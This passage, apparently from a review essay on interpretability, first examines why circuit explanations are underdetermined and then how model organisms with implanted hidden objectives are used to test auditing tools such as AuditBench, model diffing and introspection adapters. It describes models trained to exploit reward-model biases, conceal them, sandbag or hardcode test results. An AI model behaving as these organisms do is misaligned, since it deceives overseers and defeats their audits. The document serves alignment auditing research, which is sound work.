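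By contrast, the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on more functions at once, up to four. A network trained on more functions seems to have less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Language models perform many tasks but are also very large, and these experiments can't show whether the number of tasks or the size matters more. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

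### When the translation does the work

In the three-input example, the researcher did part of the computation herself by the way she read B and C. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the computation a researcher can do this way.

They studied alignment maps. An alignment map is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. Researchers swap one of the new variables between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. They usually train the map so that the network responds to swaps as a proposed algorithm would. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm if:

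- the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The result applies to the interventions researchers normally perform, which use values that actual inputs can produce. It holds because the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and select activations that make the network produce that output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network could be computing something entirely different.

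The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one by training. They used the Mary-and-John task and Pythia, a family of small language models. With a non-linear map, models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of interventions, even though they couldn't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. In another experiment, a small random network agreed more than 80% of the time with an algorithm for comparing pairs of items.

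One proposed algorithm never got far above 50%, which the researchers attribute to the size of their map. More importantly, a map failed when they tested it on names that were not in its training data. It had learned something about particular names that did not carry over to others, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of a general mechanism for the task.

### Circuits that change with the method

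Researchers who look for circuits in language models mostly avoid flexible maps, but they still have to choose which components to score and how to score them. Two studies from 2026 found that these choices have large effects.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with single MLP neurons. These are the results for EAP-IG, one of their two scoring methods:

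| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Removing the circuit for an unrelated task did almost as much damage as removing the right one. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A researcher who studied only addition could ablate its circuit, see accuracy collapse, and conclude that she had found the mechanism for addition, even though much of what she removed was needed for every task. The neuron circuits were task-specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

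Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with a second scoring method, relevance patching. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

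Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the way a program breaks ties can make two networks appear to use the same attention heads. They trained transformers to write the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary network with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The ten top-scoring heads in each had an average overlap of 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking whichever head came first in its list. The list had the same order for both networks, so the program tended to pick the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, it was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

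Other findings held up better. For proofs that combine several logical rules, Sheng and Fu examined the components outside the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse network, ablating these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, but left accuracy on the simple proofs at 99.5% or more. This supports a claim about what those components do in that network, but showing that two networks share a circuit requires more, including a rule for ties and a comparison with chance.

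### Restricting the translation

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple alignment maps. In their experiments, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. This suggests that the scores of linear maps depend more on what the network has learned. But they say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss it.

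Linearity doesn't always exclude false accounts either. Suppose a network holds x, y and z in A, B and C, adds them, and outputs 1 if the total is odd. It never compares the inputs with each other. But if a researcher swaps only the sum A + B, a linear quantity, the output always matches the prediction of the account in which the network compares x with y first. Swapping B + C works equally well for the rival account, in which the network compares y with z first.

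Researchers can measure how often a kind of map finds a mechanism that isn't there by building a network that uses one algorithm and searching it for another. The measured error rate applies to a trained network only if that network stores its variables in a similar way. Planted circuits also avoid part of the problem, because their makers don't have to search for a convenient map after training.

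### Looking for a case where the accounts disagree

A second response is to test accounts on new inputs and interventions. For example, Sutter and colleagues found that a map that had seemed perfect failed on unfamiliar names. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend looking for behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, such as characteristic failures on unusual inputs. The pizza algorithm's difficulty with opposite numbers is one such signature.

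Building is most useful when two rival accounts pass the same tests. A researcher can build both, compare them on as many inputs and interventions as she likes, and then try the most informative ones on the trained network. For the three-input function, the two accounts give the same output on every ordinary input, but an intervention separates them. If the network compares x with y first, freezing the component that holds the result leaves only z able to affect the output. If it compares y with z first, freezing the corresponding component leaves only x able to do so. But the method can only separate accounts that somebody has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that there may be many others.

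### Preferring the better explanation

If the tests can't decide, researchers might choose the explanation that is better in other ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a real disagreement. Two research groups had analysed the same model of an algorithmic task, and each had proposed a mechanism that seemed valid but was inconsistent with the other's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, properties that they believe make an explanation more likely to be true. Three of them they consider especially important for choosing between explanations:

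- **Simplicity** could mean the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently.
- **Fruitfulness** is success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was made.
- An explanation is **hard to vary** if no small change to it would increase log P(data | explanation) − complexity.

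The last of these standards requires each clause that the Redwood researchers added to the induction-head account to improve the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit explanations do well on accuracy but poorly on unification, which means explaining many observations together. They are more optimistic about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of a network's minimum accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed minimum from a shorter proof. Nobody knows yet how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

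Virtues such as simplicity won't always decide between accounts. The two accounts of the three-input function are mirror images, so any reasonable measure of simplicity ranks them equally. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. Training is also not guaranteed to find the simplest mechanism.

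Built networks could show whether explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true. Researchers could collect rival explanations of networks with known mechanisms and count how often the simpler one is right. They would have to choose the networks carefully, because compiled programs are short only because people wrote them. A test on compiled transformers would therefore make simplicity look more reliable than it may be for networks that nobody designed.

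### Accepting more than one explanation

Some disagreements may not need settling. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, and the best level depends on what they want to know. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* similarly treats the clock and the pizza as versions of one procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several partial clues together determine the answer. For instance, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together the groups leave only one. The argument assumes that each neuron responds to a single frequency, which the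 researchers found to be a good approximation in the networks they trained.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stricter view in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal computation, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer.

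The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an abstract account and a detailed one can both be right. Building several detailed versions is a good way to check that the abstract account covers them all. But the two accounts of the three-input function are equally detailed, and they disagree about what the network computes before it produces an output. Either account can be used to predict the output, but someone who plans to edit the network by removing a comparison of y with z needs to know that the network doesn't compare them.

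## Language models with implanted behaviours as tests of interpretability tools

An interpretability tool can be useful even if it doesn't show which mechanism a network uses. For instance, a company may want to know before releasing a language model whether the model behaves badly in situations that ordinary testing has missed. Researchers test tools for this job on model organisms, which are language models trained to have a particular behaviour and not to admit to it. They then see whether an investigator with the tool can find the behaviour.

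The makers of a model organism know its training data and its behaviour, but not the mechanism behind that behaviour. If they have trained a model to flatter its users, they can confirm a tool's report that the model flatters. But if the tool reports that one attention head detects requests for feedback and a later MLP layer adds the praise, they can't check this without investigating the network themselves. With a planted circuit, such as those in InterpBench, they could compare the tool's report with the known mechanism.

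Yang and Kim (2019), Adebayo and colleagues (2020) and Zhou and colleagues (2022) had earlier used the same kind of test on image classifiers. They trained classifiers on images with planted correlations, such as a background that goes with a particular label, and checked whether tools that highlight the important parts of an image pointed to the planted clue. Researchers who plant a clue still have to check that the classifier relies on it, for example by moving the background to a picture with a different label. This can show that the background affects the classifier's output, but not how the classifier uses it.

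### The auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. If a reward model makes systematic errors, the language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented errors of this kind, or biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to act on the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

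VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. This doesn't show how much the weights helped, because every team that had them also had training data. A team could have learned a lot by searching the data for mentions of reward models.

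The interpretability work on this model used sparse autoencoders that researchers had trained on the model's activations and on the invented documents. This training gave the autoencoders a chance to learn features for the biases an auditor would be looking for, an advantage that an outside auditor might lack.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

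The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can on certain tests. The institute found that sparse autoencoders and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) were useful but could be fragile and easily confused. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors examined two sandbagging models and three harmless decoys, and classified only one of the five correctly. Decoys make a game harder because the auditors lose marks for false alarms as well as for missed behaviours.

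### An open copy of the hidden objective

Other researchers could not examine Anthropic's original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They left five biases out of the examples that taught the model to act on biases, but the training documents still described those five. The trained model acted on them too, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

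The same behaviour could also arise if the documents taught the model a separate habit for each bias and the later training strengthened them all together. To find out whether the biases share a mechanism, researchers have to look inside the network.

The researchers behind the replication examined the model with an autoencoder that had not been trained on it or its documents. They added up how active each feature was at the point where the model's reply begins, and examined the top 20. One feature was active on words where the model was exploiting a bias, such as unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations, encouragement to vote and the populations of countries in brackets. It was also active on descriptions of the biases in the training documents. The researchers suggest that the model has learned a common mechanism behind these different behaviours.

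This is consistent with a general objective, but the evidence is only that the feature and the behaviours occur together. In the original Llama model, the feature mostly responds to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the decimal places and film recommendations disappear together while other behaviour stays the same.

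The researchers also knew the objective when they picked this feature, and they had chosen the prompts from the data used to train the behaviour. An auditor would have neither advantage. The researchers say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team without running an auditing game. Still, it was the most promising lead they found. Two methods that get a model to write something other than its usual replies had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model, but these methods almost never worked on the replication.

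### AuditBench

One game with one model is little evidence of which tools work in general, and human teams can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. All the models started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

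Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, implanting it with either transcripts or documents and then using either a weaker or a stronger kind of training against disclosure. The transcripts were 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. The documents were 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it, so models trained on them read descriptions of the behaviour rather than examples. The choice of training material affects how readily a model describes its own behaviour. Before the training against disclosure, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts.

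The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about that model's behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Five of the 13 sets contained an interpretability tool, two of them different kinds of steering vector:

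- A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into features, and the agent reads descriptions of the strongest ones from 50 general prompts.
- The logit lens applies the network's final readout to activations from an earlier layer, which shows the next tokens that the network already favours there.
- A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's responses in a chosen direction, here towards honesty or towards admitting its behaviour.
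- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations in words.

The best tools used only the target model's outputs, not its internals. They had a second language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results to the agent. The most successful tool had the target model continue plain text outside any conversation, which raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Having the target model write the user's messages gave 53.2%, and forcing it to begin its answers with chosen words gave 51.6%. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, none of the three methods did better than chat alone.

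Text continuation's 58.0% success rate depends heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviours. The method succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with document-trained models that had weaker training against disclosure, and on 82.6% with those that had stronger training. Since the four groups of models are equally large, the average for transcript-trained models must have been only about 31%. A simple explanation is that the document-trained models practised continuing texts while learning about their behaviour, so they may reproduce parts of those documents.

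The interpretability tools also did best on document-trained models. The table shows the average success rate of the five sets with these tools minus that of chat alone, in percentage points.

| Training data for the behaviour | Weaker training against disclosure | Stronger training against disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

These gains and losses nearly cancel out when averaged over all 56 models, but the tools differed widely. Steering towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%, 13.2 points below chat alone, so the other four sets must have averaged about three points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit in any of the four groups.

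Part of the difference between the table's columns may come from how the researchers developed the tools. They tried out designs and settings on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against disclosure. A threshold chosen on those models might be wrong for the others. Someone could check this by retuning the tools on models with the stronger training and testing them on behaviours not used in the tuning.

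The best example of an autoencoder helping is one of those 12 models, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two automated prompting tools.

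The autoencoder's features pointed the agent to a topic, and the agent then found the behaviour by asking ordinary questions. This is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that those features produce the scepticism. They might be active because the training documents repeatedly mention regulation, even if the model's opinions come from somewhere else.

No interpretability tool helped the agent discover that one model favours Anthropic researchers. When the agent had this model write user messages instead, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on transcripts.

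### Why good evidence often doesn't help

AuditBench also tested the tools without the agent. It gave a language model a tool's output and a description of the hidden behaviour, and asked whether the output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but still didn't help the agent, which AuditBench calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because a clue is much easier to recognise if you already know the answer. One AuditBench model writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the results that the tests expect. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which looks like a strong clue to anyone who knows the behaviour. The agent didn't know it, and asked general questions about puzzles and code without checking for hardcoded test results.

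Agents also often failed to use their tools. When a tool required them to write their own texts for the model to continue, they never used it in two thirds of runs. Agents given this tool succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed.

Other tools distracted the agents. Petri, an auditing program that holds many test conversations with a model and summarises them, helped agents recognise a model that defers to users even when they are wrong. Success on that behaviour rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But success on a model that withholds information when users might harm animals fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of these agents spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them admit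 to faults they didn't have.

A low score may therefore reflect the agent's weaknesses more than the tool's. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and language models have advanced a good deal since Claude Haiku 4.5. The 13 scores compare tools as used by one agent, and the ranking might change with a better agent.

Later agents may also have an unfair advantage. The 14 behaviours are public, so an agent that had learned the list in training could name ten of them at random and succeed 71% of the time without querying the models. That is well above the success rate of every tool in the original comparison. Anyone who reruns the benchmark with a newer agent should first check how well it does with no access to the models.

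Even a legitimate success on AuditBench can include nine wrong guesses. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the agent never has to conclude that a model is harmless. AuditBench therefore does not penalise an investigator for reporting behaviours that a model lacks, though such false reports would be a problem for a company deciding whether to release a model. The decoys in the sandbagging game test whether investigators make this kind of error.

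### Behaviours that nobody meant to plant

An answer key for a model's behaviour can also be incomplete, because training may produce behaviours that nobody intended. After training the first version of AuditBench, the researchers searched 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for such behaviours. In 20.3% of them, the model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message itself.

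Almost all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against disclosure. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples taught the model to produce a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

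Before the correction, an agent that correctly reported this habit would have been marked wrong against the answer key. The makers of a model organism can check for the behaviour they intended, but to rule out others they have to search for behaviours they haven't thought of. Comparing three corrected models with the original Llama revealed further side effects, such as invented facts about PRISM-4 and occasional inappropriate remarks.

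*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports a similar case, in which agents found differences between a model organism and the model it came from, but not the secret behaviour it was supposed to have. The researchers blame the model organism rather than the agents. They may be right, but a tool's developers could excuse any failure this way. The excuse is only convincing if someone shows separately that the model lacks the intended behaviour.

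### Comparing a model with the one it came from

An investigator who has the model from before the extra training can look directly at what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. One method starts with the difference between the old and new weights, which is a matrix for each part of the network. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

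ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction in the activations, v, and writes to another, u, with strength σ. The strongest term comes first. The method keeps only the first term of each matrix, adds it to the old weights, and asks the resulting model 15 questions that invite it to admit unusual habits. Another language model reads the replies and makes ten guesses.

On AuditBench, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports success rates of 85–98% for models trained on documents but only 18–38% for models trained on transcripts. The researchers suggest that the strongest term of the SVD contains the implanted behaviour and the weaker terms contain the training not to disclose it. Discarding the weaker terms would then leave a model that has the behaviour but discloses it.

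A small example shows when this would work. Suppose the behaviour adds 3 to the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 matrix, and the training against disclosure adds 1 to the bottom-right. The strongest term is then exactly the first change, and keeping it removes the second. But if the training against disclosure adds 1 to all four entries, the two changes overlap. The strongest term is then roughly

| | |
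|---|---|
| 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 |

which is a mixture of both.

The researchers say that their hypothesis is unverified. The high scores don't verify it, because the models had admitted to their behaviour about half the time before they were trained against disclosure, and anything that weakened that training might have the same effect. A useful control would be to shrink the whole weight change instead of selecting its strongest term. If that worked as well, the strongest term would have no special role.

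In this case, the answer key includes the two weight changes as well as the behaviour, because AuditBench trained the changes separately and then added them together. Comparing the strongest term with each change to see which it resembles would directly test a claim about the weights, but it wouldn't explain how the changed weights produce the behaviour.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) adds a method that needs only the models' logits, which are their scores for each possible next token. It exaggerates the differences between the original and trained models' logits, so that tokens the trained model would normally suppress appear in its replies. This method performs about as well as the one that uses the weights. It can also use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the original model.

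Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, also compares logits but doesn't generate any text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages and calculates, for each possible next token v after a text x,

Δ(v, x) = trained model's logit − original model's logit.

The method records the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, then counts which tokens appear most often. On the replication of Anthropic's model, the top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that is the subject of one of the biases. On Spanish or multilingual text, words for colours appeared, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

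Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used model organisms to build a tool as well as to test it. They fine-tuned several hundred models to have known behaviours, then trained one set of additional weights that makes all of them describe what they have learned. When they added these weights to AuditBench's 56 models, 50 gave a correct description at least once. The investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The 53% differs from the 58.0% in AuditBench's corrected results, so the two comparisons probably used different versions of the models. The drop from 50 models in 56 to a 59% success rate is another example of the tool-to-agent gap, since the agent has to pick out the correct descriptions from the false ones.

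On the replication, the success of these methods depends on what counts as finding the hidden objective:

| Method | Biases found, out of 52 | Was the underlying objective found? |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Related tokens for at least a third | "AI" was a top token, but this gives only the general theme |
| Introspection adapter | 16 | No |
| Three strongest terms of the weight change | 3, with a limit of ten guesses | The agent mentioned reward models |

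The figures in the middle column aren't directly comparable. A token such as "chocolate" is much less informative than a statement that the model puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and Kocher and colleagues could see the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. The introspection adapter's output described the biases in words but never mentioned that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models. Someone who knew only the 16 biases could correct those and leave the other 36 in place.

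More elaborate tools don't always work better. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. The language-model method usually described differences between models at a more abstract level.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a behaviour that an investigator already suspects. The model is trained on examples of the behaviour, but training can change only a small, random share of the available weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily than one that doesn't. For seven AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B, the difference from the original Qwen was clearest when 10–20% of the weights could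 change. Neither model learns much if too few weights can change, and both learn easily if too many can. The examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. Those used for the model opposed to AI regulation, for instance, dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

The researchers chose those seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so the method might do worse on subtler ones. It can also only test whether a suspected behaviour is present, so its users must already know what to look for. A positive result doesn't show how the model produces the behaviour.

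### What a correct answer says about an explanation

AuditBench's answer key is the same for all four models with a given behaviour, but training affected their internals differently. For instance, the weight changes are less concentrated in a single term in the transcript-trained models than in the document-trained ones. A tool that identified opposition to AI regulation in all four models would get full marks even if it described the same wrong mechanism each time.

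A tool can also score well without describing a mechanism. The best tool in AuditBench's comparison just had models continue pieces of text, and an introspection adapter describes behaviour without showing which activations or weights are responsible for it. A high score is therefore a reason to place some trust in a tool for finding hidden behaviours in models like these, but it doesn't establish whether the tool's account of the network is true. AuditBench adds that narrow fine-tuning may make its models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely.

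A low score doesn't refute an explanation either. The feature for programming formats may well be part of how the model hardcodes its tests, even though the agent didn't know how to use it. The agent's failure is evidence about how useful the feature was to that agent, not about what the feature does in the network.

Model organisms can still help test explanations, because they provide a behaviour that researchers can measure and an original model that mostly lacks it. If a researcher claims that the features for AI governance make a model sceptical of regulation, she could run the trained model on questions about legislation while giving those features the activations they have in the original Llama. If the claim is right, the scepticism should weaken and the model's answers on other subjects should stay much the same. If nothing changes, she would have to check whether another part of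 the network is compensating, as B does for A in the invented network. AuditBench specifies the behaviour to measure, but she has to find the mechanism by experiment, as in any other trained network.

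## Whether implanted behaviours resemble behaviours that arise on their own

Auditors are looking for bad behaviours that ordinary training produced by accident, but model organisms usually get their behaviours from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Usually, all of these texts concern the behaviour. Such narrow training can change the model in ways the behaviour doesn't require, and a tool may detect those changes instead of anything that would also be present in a model that acquired the behaviour by accident.

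### Reading the fine-tuning from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, which they had not chosen for any connection with the fine-tuning. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each position j, they then calculated

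δⱼ = average over texts x of [ h′ⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x) ],

where h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation vector and h is the original's.

Averaging removes changes that vary from text to text and keeps those that appear on every text. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the first of which represents baking. On two texts, the original model's activations are (0, 5) and (0, −4), and the fine-tuned model's are (3, 5.5) and (3, −4.5). The differences are (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), so the average is (3, 0). The fine-tuned model represents baking on both texts, although neither is about baking.

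The researchers read the average difference in three ways. The logit lens converts it directly into tokens. Patchscope inserts it into the model at the end of a prompt that repeats one token after another, and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model answers everyday requests. For example, a steered model that had been trained on false facts about cakes was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it started writing about a method for baking cakes.

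The tests covered 33 model organisms built from 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice on a subject such as medicine, and six kept a secret word in a guessing game. The last had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. Depending on the model and the kind of organism, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For the organism with the cat preference, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so the method can reveal a preference that the training data never mentions.

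An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. It could send the same prompt to the fine-tuned model and the original in one exchange.

| What the agent had | Broad objective identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 exchanges | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 exchanges, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

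With the differences, the agent did more than twice as well on the broad objective and about 30 times better on the details. The second ratio is large partly because the agent almost never got the details right without the differences.

### How narrow training leaves the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict those texts slightly better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with that of the original model. In the two-dimensional example, this changes (3, 5.5) to (0, 5.5). This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the replacement comes from another model instead of another input.

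If the explanation is right, removing the trace should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts and better at predicting ordinary ones. All three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, but only Qwen and Llama got better at predicting ordinary ones. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that replacing them along other directions also made its predictions worse.

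Another remedy is to make the training less narrow. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents that taught each model its false facts. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents greatly reduced the trace, and with equal amounts the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. Mixing also made Llama learn the false facts less well. This effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that a model can learn the false facts without constantly representing their subject.

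A tool can therefore do well on a model organism by detecting how researchers implanted the behaviour. Suppose a chatbot has learned to flatter people because users rated flattering answers highly in millions of conversations, on topics from tax to gardening. Those conversations share no subject that the model could learn to represent on every text. A tool that found the cake model by detecting cake-related content in unrelated contexts would have no similar clue here, even if the chatbot flattered its users constantly.

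The researchers also looked for traces of the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and found little or none. Training on specialised material left weaker traces when the material was broader than the model organisms' training data. But when the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before the chatbot training, so that the difference included both kinds of training, the late, narrow training still stood out and the agent did about as well as before.

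### Equal behaviour, unequal results

A model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They built 61 models from two small ones. Some were trained to treat false facts about cakes as true, some to favour Italian food, and some to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

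The researchers implanted each behaviour in seven ways. Six added training to a finished model, which is how most model organisms are made. The seventh, "integrated" training, was meant to be more realistic. One of the original models, OLMo, has public training data, so the researchers could rerun a late stage of its training with some of the data changed to favour the behaviour. That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

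How easily tools could find a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted it. Activation oracles and steering had their lowest or nearly lowest scores on the integrated models for every behaviour. The one clear exception was the logit lens on the preference for Italian food. For the other training methods, the order of difficulty changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model.

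The behaviours were even harder to find after distillation, in which new models learned from the answers of the directly trained ones. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time on average in the distilled models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the distilled models avoid the unnatural style of the original training texts because they see the behaviour only in another model's ordinary answers.

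Mixing in ordinary data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. The results may differ partly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant. In Minder and colleagues' Llama experiment, mixing weakened the false beliefs as well as the trace, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from a weaker implant.

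Fine-tuning can also make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and the models had become worse at ordinary conversation and reasoned unnaturally. Wang and colleagues retrained them with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. Results from the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

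Their own medical models show that this relationship isn't always so simple. They trained Llama models to let a patient's sex, age or race influence a medical decision. They then examined the models with the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. For the racial bias, the lens tended to reveal more in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the sex bias, it tended to reveal less in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Damage to a model is therefore a reason to distrust a tool's score, but it doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low.

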